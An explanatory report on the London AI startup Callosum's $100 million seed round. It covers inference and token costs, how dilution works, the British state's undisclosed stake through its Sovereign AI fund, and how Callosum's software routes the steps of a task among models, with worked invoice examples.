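# Callosum's $100 million funding round and the British state as shareholder

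## Why is AI costly to run, and how do startups raise money?

On 20 August 2026, Callosum announced that it had raised $100 million in a seed round led by the venture capital firm Atomico. Callosum is a London startup whose software divides AI work among different models and chips. Dina (2026) reported in *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper* that the British state also bought shares through its Sovereign AI fund.

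### Models, tokens and inference

An AI model that writes text or code consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for doing arithmetic on them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions. Training ends after weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as the model has users.

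Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. At every step the chip has to read the model's data from memory again, according to *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026), a post from an AI chip company. A long answer therefore costs more to produce than a short one, and sellers charge by the token. They usually quote a price per million tokens, which is higher for output (what the model writes) than for input (what it reads).

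A few years ago most of the money went on training. Futurum (2026), a market research firm, puts training at 73.9% of spending on infrastructure for AI platforms in 2022, and finds that inference drew level in 2024 and pulled ahead in 2025. Gartner (2026), another research firm, says inference overtook training a year later than that. It forecasts that inference will account for $23.3 billion of this year's spending on rented AI infrastructure and training for $19 billion, which gives inference a 55% share, and that this share will reach 59% in 2027. Deloitte estimates that inference will make up two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023, according to Kahn (2026), *Startup aiming to break Nvidia’s strangehold on AI data center workloads*. The three firms measure different things, which probably explains much of their disagreement over size and date. Gartner, for instance,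 counts only machines that customers rent through the cloud, and so leaves out the data centres that the largest technology companies build for their own use. All three find a shift from training to inference.

Companies that develop their own models are a partial exception. The research group Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter alone it was $9.863 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. These totals combine training and inference, so they don't show how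 much Anthropic spent on serving customers.

### Agents, and what one task costs

Gartner attributes the shift to businesses moving from developing models to using them all day in their operations, and to more of that use coming from agents. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in steps. The program sends the model a goal and a description of the situation, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or clicking a button. The program performs the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the next decision. Each exchange is a model call.

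Suppose a company wants an agent to enter a supplier's invoice into its accounts. The agent has to open the email, read the attachment, find the supplier's record, match the invoice to an order, fill in a form field by field, compare the totals and deal with an error if a date is in the wrong format. This one request may take forty calls. Callosum's founders have this sort of work in mind. Jascha Achterberg, one of the two, told Kahn that a single model is perfectly fine for simple problems, but that automating payments or computer use takes a great many steps. Some jobs are much longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, describes engineering work that runs for days, in which the model directs hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

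If the invoice takes 40 calls, each with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, it uses 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens in total. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. According to Franzen, DeepSeek charges $0.15 and $0.60 for V4.1-Flash outside peak hours.

| Model | Input: 200,000 tokens | Output: 20,000 tokens | Total |
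|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.60 | $0.80 | $2.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.03 | $0.012 | $0.042 |

The first bill is 57 times the second. At DeepSeek's peak rates, which are double its off-peak rates (DeepSeek, 2026), it is still more than 28 times as large. The difference matters little for one invoice, but 10,000 invoices a month would cost $24,000 in the first case and $420 in the second at off-peak rates.

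List prices like these can change within days. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, the latest version of V4.1-Flash cost $0.15 and $0.60 on 26 November 2026, the same as DeepSeek's own off-peak rate, but it had been far cheaper two days before, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). Several sellers can compete to offer this model because it is open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek lets anyone download the parameters and run them. Doubleword's *Open-weight models, wholesale prices* lists it at $0.12 and $0.48 for customers who can wait for their answers. That discount suits an agent poorly, because each of its forty calls depends on the one before and the delays add up. Anthropic offers a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times as fast for twice the price,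 which would bring the invoice to $4.80.

The example also simplifies in a way that flatters long tasks, because it holds every call to the same length. Agents commonly resend the whole conversation at each turn, so the cost grows with the square of the length of the session, as Oz, in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*, points out. Suppose the invoice agent kept each of its own 500-token replies in the text that it sends back. The second call would carry one old reply, the third two, and the fortieth 39. Over the whole task that adds

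500 × (1 + 2 + … + 39) = 500 × 780 = 390,000 input tokens,

nearly twice the original input, and at Fable's price another $3.12. Sellers soften this with caching, which means that they store the processed form of text the model has already read and charge much less when the same text comes round again. Anthropic's rate for cached input is $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal one. If the agent paid full price for each old reply the first time it went back in and the cached rate after that, the extra $3.12 would shrink to about 23 cents, leaving aside any fee for storing the text. DeepSeek's discount is of the same order, $0.003 against $0.15.

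A buyer can use different models for the forty calls. If Fable 5.2 handled the ten hardest and V4.1-Flash the other thirty, processing the invoice would cost about 63 cents, roughly a quarter of the all-Fable price. The buyer saves this much only if the cheaper model gets its thirty calls right. A wrong supplier number in step six can spoil the thirty-four steps that follow, and someone then has to pay to run the task again or correct it by hand.

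### Chips and APIs

Part of the price of a token pays for the chip that computed it. Most AI runs on GPUs, or graphics processing units. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on screens, which takes a vast number of similar small calculations, and a GPU does many of them at once. This also suits AI models, because running one mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs in AI data centres.

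Training is a large part of the reason those data centres are filled with identical chips. To train a large model, engineers spread one calculation over thousands of GPUs, which have to stop repeatedly to combine their results. A slow chip holds up all the others, and a chip from another manufacturer needs its own version of the software. Buying a single kind avoids both problems. Callosum describes this history more critically, saying that the industry made a "simple bet" on identical chips, which worked remarkably well, and that a practical choice then became an assumption.

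Inference has less need for uniform hardware. One customer's request doesn't depend on another's, so the two can run on different kinds of chip without either waiting for the other. A data centre can even process a prompt on one machine (prefill) and generate the answer on another (decode). Operators are also under pressure to get more out of each data centre. Talpade uses Goldman Sachs figures to show demand for inference growing 24-fold between 2026 and 2030 while data-centre capacity grows 2.2-fold. Cerebras, where Talpade's post appeared, sells hardware for inference and gains if people expect a shortage, and any four-year forecast of AI demand deserves some doubt. But companies that could produce more tokens from the same electricity would benefit even if the gap were much smaller.

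Customers seldom see any of this machinery, because they reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another, usually over the internet. The customer's program sends some text and the name of a model, and the seller's program sends back the answer and charges the account for the tokens. Doubleword offers more than a dozen models through one API that follows OpenAI's format, so a customer can switch between them with a small change to the request. The seller chooses which chip runs the model. Customers also use Callosum's commercial service, Tailored Inference, through APIs, so the company can change the models and chips behind them.

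### Selling shares to pay for it

A startup with a product like this has to pay engineers and rent chips long before its customers' fees cover either. Banks rarely lend to such a company because it has no profits to pay interest from and little property to offer as security. So it sells shares, usually to venture capital funds, which expect many of their companies to fail and hope a few will become valuable enough to make up for the rest.

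Each sale of new shares is called a round. The seed round comes early, often before the company has much revenue, and later rounds are named by letter, such as Series A and Series B. These names are used loosely and are not a reliable guide to a round's size. Proskauer (2026), a law firm that worked on Callosum's deal, calls it one of the largest seed investments that any European company has raised. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Atomico on Callosum’s US$100 Million Series Seed* (2026) calls the same deal a "Series Seed". That label usually means an early round in which investors receive their own class of shares, with rights that the founders' ordinary shares lack, such as getting their money back first if the company is later sold for a low price.

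The lead investor negotiates the price and main terms, examines the company, and usually invests the most. The other investors mostly accept what the lead has agreed. Atomico led Callosum's round, and hired Latham & Watkins to advise on the deal and Proskauer as specialist counsel on AI.

A company's shareholder register records who owns how many shares. Investors usually speak of the "cap table", short for capitalisation table, which also shows each holder's percentage and often counts shares promised to staff. A new round changes every percentage in it. Suppose a company has 8 million shares, and investors agree to put in $100 million at a post-money valuation of $500 million, that is, a value for the whole company that includes the new cash. The business was therefore worth $400 million before the money arrived, or $50 a share. The investors' $100 million buys 2 million new shares, the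 total rises to 10 million, and the newcomers own 20%. The general rule is

investors' stake = money invested ÷ post-money valuation.

A founder who held 4 million shares still holds 4 million, but they now make up 40% of the company instead of 50%. This drop in percentage is called dilution. At $50 a share, the founder's stake is worth $200 million both before and after the sale, so the founder is no poorer on paper. But the founder gives up a share of future gains and, in most cases, of the votes.

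The $500 million valuation and the share numbers are invented. *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) notes that Callosum disclosed neither its valuation nor the public fund's part of the $100 million, and warns that anyone who attaches a post-money figure to the deal is making it up. The same $100 million would have bought 10% of the company at a valuation of $1 billion, and a third of it at $300 million. In the invented example, an investor who supplied a tenth of the money would own 2% of the company, and only 1.6% after a second round of the same proportions, unless it bought more shares to maintain its percentage.

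## What did Callosum announce in August 2026, and what did it not disclose?

Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg met around 2019 as doctoral students at Cambridge. Their first company, Callosum Ltd, dates from 13 November 2024, according to CorpSignals' *Callosum Ltd*, an unofficial copy of data from Companies House, Britain's company register. A parent company, Callosum Technologies Ltd, followed in August 2025 and took control of Callosum Ltd within two weeks. The founders gave their work little publicity until 26 February 2026, when they announced they had raised $10.25 million.

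### From February to August

Plural, a European venture fund, led the February round. Its co-founders include Taavet Hinrikus, of the money-transfer company Wise, and Ian Hogarth, the first chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Kahn names Charlie Songhurst, Stan Boland and John Lazar among the individuals who invested their own money alongside Plural.

Reports disagree about whether the state was already an investor at that point. Dina lists the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds research, alongside Plural, and Preqin's investment database entry *Callosum Technologies Ltd* lists ARIA as joining the round. But Akarca told Kahn that ARIA was giving the company a grant and had not invested. DCVC, an American venture fund that bought shares in August, also calls ARIA's money "non-equity", meaning that ARIA received no shares in return. The founder and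 a later investor would know who owns shares in the company, so their account is more credible.

On 16 April, at the launch of the Sovereign AI fund, the state promised to buy shares in Callosum. The UK government's press release, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, stated that the fund's first equity investment "will be" in the company, but gave no amount. According to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), the fund's chair, James Wise, boasted that evening that it had met one company's founders on a Monday, examined the business on Tuesday and decided on Wednesday.

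Callosum's own deal took longer to complete. In its August announcement, reproduced in AlbionVC's *Callosum raises $100m seed round to build the Intelligent Systems layer*, the company said that the fund had announced in April that it was investing, and that the new round made "that commitment official". Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, also said the government had announced "plans to invest" in April. The "first investment" was therefore a stated intention for four months, and neither side has said whether a signed agreement supported it.

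Meanwhile, in July, Sovereign AI (2026) reported that it had invested in CuspAI, a Cambridge company that uses AI to design materials, as part of a $450 million Series B. On 3 August the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) announced an investment in a British chip company. UKTN's *Callosum raises £73.5m to ‘redefine how humanity computes’* (2026) and Pulse 2.0's *Callosum Raises $100 Million Seed Funding To Build Heterogeneous AI Compute Platform* call Callosum's August round the fund's first investment, which is probably true only in the sense that Callosum was the first company the fund named. It may well not have been the first in which the fund held shares.

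According to Dina, reports appeared in May of talks about a much larger round, of up to $100 million. The reports came a month after the government's announcement, but this timing doesn't show that public backing brought in the private investors. Such talks usually start well before a journalist hears of them, so Atomico may have been interested before April.

On 20 August Callosum announced the full $100 million, or £73.5 million at the day's exchange rate. Atomico led the round, and Tech.eu's *Callosum raises $100M seed round* reports "significant participation" by Plural, DCVC and the Sovereign AI fund, along with individual investors. Norrsken VC's *Building the intelligence system for the next era of AI* (2026) lists Norrsken as an investor too. AlbionVC describes itself as a backer but does not say in which round it invested. Including February's funding, Callosum has raised $110.25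 million by selling shares.

Dina calls Callosum a Cambridge startup, but six months earlier the same news site called it London-based in The Next Web's *Callosum raises $10.25 million to challenge entrenched AI compute models* (2026). The fund's own account, Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026), accounts for both descriptions, since it reports that the founders started the company in Cambridge and have its headquarters in London. Its registered office is also in London, at 56 Leman Street, but this is weak evidence of where the company works because CorpSignals counts ninety companies at that address and thinks it is probably a virtual one.

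### The product, the partners and the plans

Callosum opened the first of its Tailored Inference APIs on the day it announced the funding. The APIs are meant to let developers use unfamiliar AI chips without rewriting their applications, which Callosum says often takes months. It is unclear how widely available the APIs were. Callosum described its platform as already in production, and SiliconANGLE's *AI workload optimization startup Callosum raises $100M* (2026) reported the launch of a cloud service. But Lunden (2026), in *Callosum raises $100M to build an alternative to winner-takes-all in AI*, found a product page that invited customers and chip companies to get in touch, and could not tell whether the service had launched commercially. Both accounts can be true if Callosum was running its software privately for a few customers before opening the service to everyone.

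Callosum named no customers in its August announcement. It mentioned financial services, DCVC mentioned fast-growing application companies that use many tokens, and a conference listing, AI Engineer's *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence* (2026), adds cybersecurity and enterprise automation. Callosum promised to announce further customers and partnerships "in the coming months". In early November, it was advertising the APIs on its home page, still without naming any users.

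The most prominent partner is Cerebras, an American company that makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many separate chips. The two companies will add these processors to Tailored Inference, and the performance figures that Callosum published in August come from this work. Andrew Feldman, who has a commercial interest as chief executive of Cerebras, told Tech.eu that the combination would let customers build AI systems that "simply weren't practical before". Callosum called the partnership a "shared bet" and did not say how many processors it would use, at what price or for how long. Cerebras is not among the named investors.

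The announcement also names three smaller chip partners, Rebellions of South Korea, Axelera of the Netherlands and Tendrils of Britain, and the server maker Supermicro. Lunden's list is longer and includes Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Furiosa and Normal Computing. A company listed as a partner may be doing very little. Normal Computing, for example, had yet to release a product, and Achterberg told Lunden that Callosum wanted to work with such companies early so that their chips would fit its software from the start. Callosum wants to loosen the industry's dependence on Nvidia, but its software has to run on Nvidia's GPUs because most customers already use them. Callosum is also working with Oriole Networks and Lumai, which move or process data with light, in an ARIA-funded laboratory.

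Lunden notes that her list includes none of the AI model companies, although choosing among models is half of what the software does. Achterberg said these companies would come later, probably starting with those that offer open-weight models. Their absence matters less than the absence of chips would, because Callosum can run open-weight models without anyone's permission. It can pay to use closed models through their developers' APIs, as other customers do, but it would then have no say over which chips ran them and no protection against price increases.

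Callosum intends to spend the money on developing the technology, working more with chip companies and hiring. DCVC says Callosum will also buy computing power, which could use up a large part of the total if it rents chips before its customers place orders. Lunden reports that the company had already hired from industry and universities and was looking for more people, but Callosum gave no headcount. In February, the founders told Kahn that they would start expanding into the United States and building their own hardware infrastructure. Neither plan appears in the August announcement, and Callosum hasn't said whether it has dropped them.

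### The valuation, the state's cheque and its rights

Besides withholding its valuation and the size of the state's cheque, Callosum published nothing about the rights attached to the state's shares.

Without the valuation, nobody outside the deal can say how much of Callosum the founders gave up, or how optimistic investors had to be to accept the price. Taxpayers also have no baseline for judging the investment later. If another investor values Callosum at $600 million next year, the state will have a paper gain if it bought in at $300 million and a paper loss if it bought in at $1 billion.

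In May, before the round, CorpSignals' *Callosum Technologies Ltd* listed two individuals, almost certainly the founders, as each holding more than 25% of the parent company, so everyone else together held less than half. If the August investors then bought 20%, each founder would still have more than 20%, provided neither sold any shares.

The state invested less than £73.5 million, because its fund supplied only part of the round. The whole round was equal to 14.7% of the fund's £500 million. If the state put in no more than Atomico did, as is usual for an investor that isn't leading, its share was at most half the round, or about £37 million. *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* relays Bloomberg's description of the investment as "significant", and Lunden calls the fund a major investor, but either description could fit £10 million or £30 million.

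The state's percentage of Callosum depends on the size of its cheque and the company's valuation, both of which are undisclosed. The cheques and valuations below are invented, and pounds are converted to dollars at the rate implied by £73.5 million for $100 million.

| State's cheque | Stake at a $300 million post-money valuation | At $500 million | At $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
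| £15 million | 6.8% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| £30 million | 13.6% | 8.2% | 4.1% |

The largest stake in the table is twenty times the smallest. The size of the state's cheque also matters for additionality, meaning what public money brought about that would not have happened anyway. If the state supplied £5 million, the other investors could probably have covered it, and the round would have gone ahead without the government. If the state supplied £30 million, about two-fifths of the total, Atomico would have had to find another large investor or settle for a smaller round.

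A percentage alone wouldn't show what the state can do with its shares. Investors in startups often negotiate a seat on the board, regular access to the accounts, or the right to buy more shares in later rounds. Some can veto a sale of the company. In April the government said it had secured a right of first refusal over future investments in several of the six startups it was giving time on public supercomputers. It mentioned no such right over Callosum, which was to receive equity investment instead. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the state, as a shareholder, could stop a foreign company from buying Callosum.

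Atomico had much more information. Proskauer (2026) advised it on how Callosum's products work, who owns the technology, and what the company has agreed with customers and suppliers. None of this is public, as is usual in a private deal. Secrecy is harder to defend when one of the buyers is spending public money, although a company has some reason to hide its valuation from competitors and from the investors it will negotiate with next.

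Part of the answer may already be in the public register. A British company must notify Companies House within a month of issuing new shares, stating how many it issued and the price paid for each. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares gives the post-money valuation, excluding any shares promised to staff. The company's articles of association, also public, set out the rights of each class of share, though investors often put other rights in a private agreement.

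CorpSignals records two such share issues in 2026, on 23 January and 23 March. Both are too early for the August round, and the minister's reference to "plans" makes it unlikely that the state bought shares in March. The investors' names may take longer to appear than the share price. A company normally reports changes in its list of shareholders once a year. The parent company dates from 13 August 2025, so its first annual statement was due to run up to a date just before the round was announced. If the investors received their shares after that date, the state's holding might not appear in a list until 2027.

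### How large is it for a European seed round?

Callosum calls this one of the largest seed rounds ever raised in Europe. Latham & Watkins and Proskauer repeat the claim, but both worked for Atomico on the deal. UKTN limits the comparison to companies based in Britain, and none of the four gives a ranking.

Most seed rounds raise a few million dollars, so $100 million is exceptional, but at least three companies have raised more. Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, raised slightly more in its June 2023 seed round, at €105 million. According to press reports, two companies raised far more in 2026. AMI Labs, the Paris company of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised about $1 billion, and Ineffable Intelligence in London raised about $1.1 billion. Ineffable is led by David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Sovereign AI (2026) backs it too. Callosum's round therefore ranks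 fourth at best, so "one of the largest" is accurate but imprecise.

The claim also depends on what the $10.25 million February round is called. Kahn described it simply as a funding round. By August, Callosum was calling it "pre-seed", a common name for money raised before the seed round, and Preqin uses the same label. The two descriptions are consistent, but if Callosum had called the February round its seed, the $100 million would have been a Series A, a stage at which companies routinely raise more.

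## How does Callosum divide a task among AI models?

Callosum's software turns the steps of a task into separate modules, which the company calls blocks. It then sends each block to the AI model best suited to it, according to SiliconANGLE. Simple blocks go to low-cost algorithms and difficult ones to frontier models, which are the most capable and usually the most expensive. Some blocks need no AI model. AI Engineer's profile of the company describes a mix of model calls and deterministic operations, which are ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input.

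Customers can choose not to have their tasks divided this way. On its home page, Callosum offers them either the best models on the fastest hardware or a service that fits their workloads to "the right models, algorithms and chips".

### An invoice in blocks

Round Treasury uses Callosum to extract structured data from invoices and receipts, according to the same AI Engineer profile. The profile gives the time per document but not the blocks or models used, so the walk-through below is based on how invoice systems generally work.

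Suppose a supplier emails a scanned invoice. Ordinary code checks the file type, splits the file into pages and straightens them. A small model that accepts images then picks out the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date, each line of goods, the tax and the total. Code adds up the lines, compares the result with the printed total and looks up the supplier in the company's records. If everything agrees, the invoice doesn't need to go to a large model. If the lines come to $1,150 and the printed total is $1,050, the software sends the page to a frontier model with a narrow question, such as whether a handwritten note in the margin refers to a discount. Code then puts the answers into one record in the accounts program's format, and passes the invoice to a person if the figures still disagree.

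Combining the results is easy in this case because each block fills in different fields. It would be harder if several models each wrote part of a report and two of them disagreed about a fact.

*Null over wrong* (Mittal, Mauch and John, 2026) describes a different division of work in the invoice reader at Bill, a payments company. A frontier model works on each invoice layout once, when Bill first sets it up, and writes detailed instructions for extracting the data. A lightweight model follows those instructions on every later invoice. If the instructions cost $2 to write and 1,000 invoices share the layout, the frontier model adds a fifth of a cent to each. Bill's engineers also built three validation gates. They prefer a blank field to a wrong one, because an invoice with a blank just goes to a person, while a wrong number causes trouble later in the accounts.

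A high price doesn't guarantee that a model suits a block. Doubleword's *Structured Data Extraction* tested five models on 626 scanned receipts. Qwen3-VL-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, beat GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, at a twelfth of the cost per receipt. A larger Qwen model reached 93% accuracy for under a tenth of a cent per receipt. Doubleword sells access to open-weight models and so benefits from this result, though it invites readers to repeat the test. If the result also holds for invoices, a customer with simple documents may need only one well-chosen small model and no routing.

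Callosum's own published examples involve less orderly work. Adrian Bertagnoli, a founding engineer, described two of them at AI Engineer's 2026 European conference. In one, an agent navigates websites by looking at images of the pages. Bertagnoli said "you don't need GPT to zoom for you", so Callosum had less capable models zoom in and left harder decisions to a larger one.

The other example deals with long documents. A model can usually find a single fact in a very long prompt, but it does worse when the answer depends on information throughout the text. Bertagnoli said the decline starts at roughly 30% to 60% of the maximum prompt length. Recursive language models, which researchers at MIT introduced in October 2025, avoid the problem by keeping the document in a file outside the prompt. The model writes short programs to search the file and sends each extract to another copy of itself,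 which can answer or divide the work again. Callosum's version sends the extracts to different models on different chips.

Such a system could check an invoice against a 300-page supply contract by searching for the product's code and sending a small model only the clauses that mention it. But a keyword search misses passages that make the same point in other words, as AI Engineer notes in its written version of the talk. If the discount clause never mentions the product code, the search will miss it, and even the best model will answer without it.

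### Predicting the best model

Once the blocks exist, the software has to choose a model for each. This is model routing. DCVC describes the aim as using the cheapest available model on the cheapest available hardware, within constraints that the customer has set. In mathematical terms, the problem is to

minimise the total cost of the blocks,

subject to: probability that the whole task succeeds ≥ Q, and total time ≤ T,

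where the customer chooses the quality target Q and the time limit T. Callosum's investors and engineers have described this goal in words, and the formula is a standard way of writing it down. Li and Du (2026), in *HACO*, set up a similar problem for AI agents. They minimise cost subject to a target probability of success, but they count delay as part of the cost instead of setting a separate limit.

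Suppose three of the invoice blocks need a model: reading the fields, matching the lines to an order and explaining any discrepancy. A cheap model costs $0.01 and takes two seconds per block, with success rates of 99%, 95% and 80% on the three blocks. An expensive one costs $0.10 and takes six seconds per block, with success rates of 99.5%, 99% and 97%. The blocks run one after another, so their times add up. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three succeed is the product of their success rates.

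| Blocks given to the expensive model | Cost | Chance that all three succeed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.03 | 75% | 6 seconds |
| Discrepancy | $0.12 | 91% | 10 seconds |
| Matching and discrepancy | $0.21 | 95% | 14 seconds |
| All three | $0.30 | 96% | 18 seconds |

The four other ways to assign the blocks are each less accurate than an assignment in the table at the same price. With a quality target of 90% and a limit of 12 seconds, the best choice is to use the expensive model only for the discrepancy. No assignment reaches 95% within 12 seconds, so a customer who wanted that quality would have to wait longer or run one of the models on a faster chip.

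Real workloads have too many possible assignments of calls to models to test them all. With five models and forty calls, there are about 9 × 10²⁷. The software therefore needs estimates of how well each model will do on each kind of block, and the quality of the routing depends on those estimates.

At first Callosum's engineers assigned subtasks by hand, giving certain simple ones to simple models. They have since built a layer that detects how complex a task is and predicts the best model and hardware for it, Bertagnoli told a member of the audience. He did not say what data the predictor was trained on or how often it is right. The customer overpays if the software overrates a subtask's difficulty and gets a worse answer if it underrates it.

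Li and Du's published method shows one way to make such estimates. Their program keeps two numbers for each candidate, α and β, which both start at 1. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 1. The program adds the grade to α and 1 minus the grade to β, and estimates the candidate's quality as α ÷ (α + β). A candidate with eight perfect answers and two worthless ones has α = 9 and β = 3, for an estimate of 0.75. The program also calculates how uncertain each estimate is, and ranks candidates with short records somewhat higher than their estimates alone would, so that a promising new model gets work. But the estimates can be only as good as the grades. If the grading model overlooks a wrong date, the estimate for the model that wrote it will be too high.

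An average also hides differences between invoices. A model may read 99% of typed invoices correctly but 60% of handwritten ones, and a predictor that cannot distinguish the two types will send both to the same model.

Li and Du's system reduces the risk of a bad choice by hedging, or sending the same request to several candidates at once. If two candidates each have an 80% chance of success and fail independently, both fail only 4% of the time. The system returns the answer of the highest-ranked candidate whose run succeeds and doesn't compare the answers afterwards, so hedging protects better against a crashed server than against a misread digit. Li and Du report higher output quality, with fewer tokens and less delay than running every candidate in parallel, though using fewer tokens is easy by that standard because running every candidate uses about the most tokens of any option.

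### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade puts off the choice until there is an answer to examine. The software sends the block to a cheap model, checks the answer, and escalates to an expensive model only if the answer fails the check. Suppose the cheap call costs $0.01, the expensive call costs $0.10 and the check accepts 70% of the cheap answers. Every invoice needs the first call and 30% need the second, so the expected cost per invoice is

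0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = $0.04,

before the cost of checking. Sending everything to the expensive model would cost $0.10. A perfect predictor, which sent each invoice straight to the right model, would bring the cost down to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = $0.037. With these prices even perfect foresight would save only another third of a cent, because the wasted cheap calls cost so little.

The check can cost up to six cents per invoice before the cascade loses its advantage. A check that adds up the invoice's lines in code costs almost nothing. Having a frontier model review every answer could use up most of the saving, because that model has to process the same invoice.

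Cascades also make the slowest cases slower. If the cheap call takes two seconds and the expensive one six, the average falls from six seconds to 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8, but an escalated invoice takes eight. With a seven-second limit, the cascade would be late on three invoices in ten, while the expensive model alone would always be on time. Cascades are therefore better suited to background work than to work where a customer is waiting, which suits prediction.

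In the example, the check accepts 70% of the answers, and some of those will be wrong. If 5% of them are, 3.5% of all invoices enter the accounts with an error and without reaching the expensive model. If each error costs $5 of somebody's time, the cascade's saving of six cents per invoice is wiped out once it adds more than 1.2 errors per hundred invoices compared with using the expensive model throughout. Comparing the lines with the total will catch many misread amounts, but not a wrong date or invoice number.

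Both methods are older than Callosum. FrugalGPT, a 2023 system from Stanford, used a cascade. RouteLLM, which researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere released in 2024, trained a predictor on people's preferences between models' answers. Bertagnoli described only prediction in his talk. Callosum may also escalate when an answer fails a check, since the two methods work well together when the predictor chooses the first model and the check catches some of the predictor's mistakes.

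### How errors compound

Dividing a task creates more places for it to go wrong. If a task has ten steps, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Four tasks in ten contain at least one error, although each step looks reliable by itself. Entering an invoice into a company's accounts, the earlier example, took forty calls, and the chance of completing forty steps without an error is only 13%. To complete ten steps correctly 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.5% of the time.

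Errors are seldom fully independent. A blurred scan makes several steps fail on the same invoice, which leaves more of the other invoices free of errors. If all the errors fell on the same 5% of invoices, the other 95% would be error-free. If no invoice had more than one error, only half would be. The 60% figure lies between these limits, and a company has to run whole tasks to find out what share its own system completes without error.

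Small losses of accuracy from cheaper models add up in the same way. Ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time give a perfect result in 90% of cases. If a router moves five of them to a model that succeeds 95% of the time, the share of perfect results drops to 74%. The customer would see a loss of more than sixteen percentage points on the finished work, even though testing each step separately would show a loss of four points on those five steps.

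Checks between the blocks can recover much of the lost reliability. If the software catches and corrects four-fifths of the errors at each of ten steps that are 95% reliable, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a perfect run rises from 60% to 90%. Ordinary code also helps, because it leaves fewer steps where a model can make a mistake. If code handles four of the ten steps without error, the chance of a perfect run is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, even without checks.

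### When several agents beat one

Callosum's plans go beyond a fixed sequence of blocks. Danyal Akarca, its chief executive, told DCVC that a system might have "10 or 20 models interacting", and Bertagnoli spoke of agents that work together on long tasks. Such systems involve extra work, because each agent has to learn from messages what the others have done.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team to find out when dividing a task helps. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system pooled their outputs. In centralised teams, one agent coordinated the others and checked their work. Agents in decentralised teams exchanged messages as equals, and hybrid teams combined central control with direct messages between agents. The researchers tested 260 configurations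 on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

Teams did best on financial analysis, where centralised coordination improved on a single agent's score by 80.8%. This is a relative gain, so if a single agent scored 30%, the team would score about 54%. Financial questions are easy to divide because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. On web browsing, decentralised teams gained 9.2%. On a game that required planning, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Each move in a plan depends on the moves before it, so little of the work can be divided, and messages between agents use up tokens that a single agent could have used on the problem. Some of that loss comes from the experiment's token limit, which a customer who valued accuracy enough could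 raise for a team.

Extra agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than 45% of a task. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so more tasks are now above that line. Reading a clean invoice is probably far above it, so the reason to divide that work would be to lower its cost. The 45% line is only a rough guide because the statistical model behind it explains a little over a third of the variation in performance (R² = 0.373), though the model did pick the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that the researchers had held back for testing.

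Kim and colleagues also found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, while centralised teams amplified them 4.4-fold because the coordinator caught some before they reached the final answer. In the invoice pipeline, the code that compares the lines with the total also catches errors, at much lower cost.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, also found that better models reduce the benefit of teams. They ran tests on 15 datasets covering work such as programming, mathematics and travel planning. On one set of short programming problems, earlier researchers had raised an OpenAI model's score from 52.2% to 68.2% by using a team. When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer Google model, the team led by only 1.2 percentage points. Across nine datasets, the teams used between 1.2 and 220 times as many input tokens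 as a single agent.

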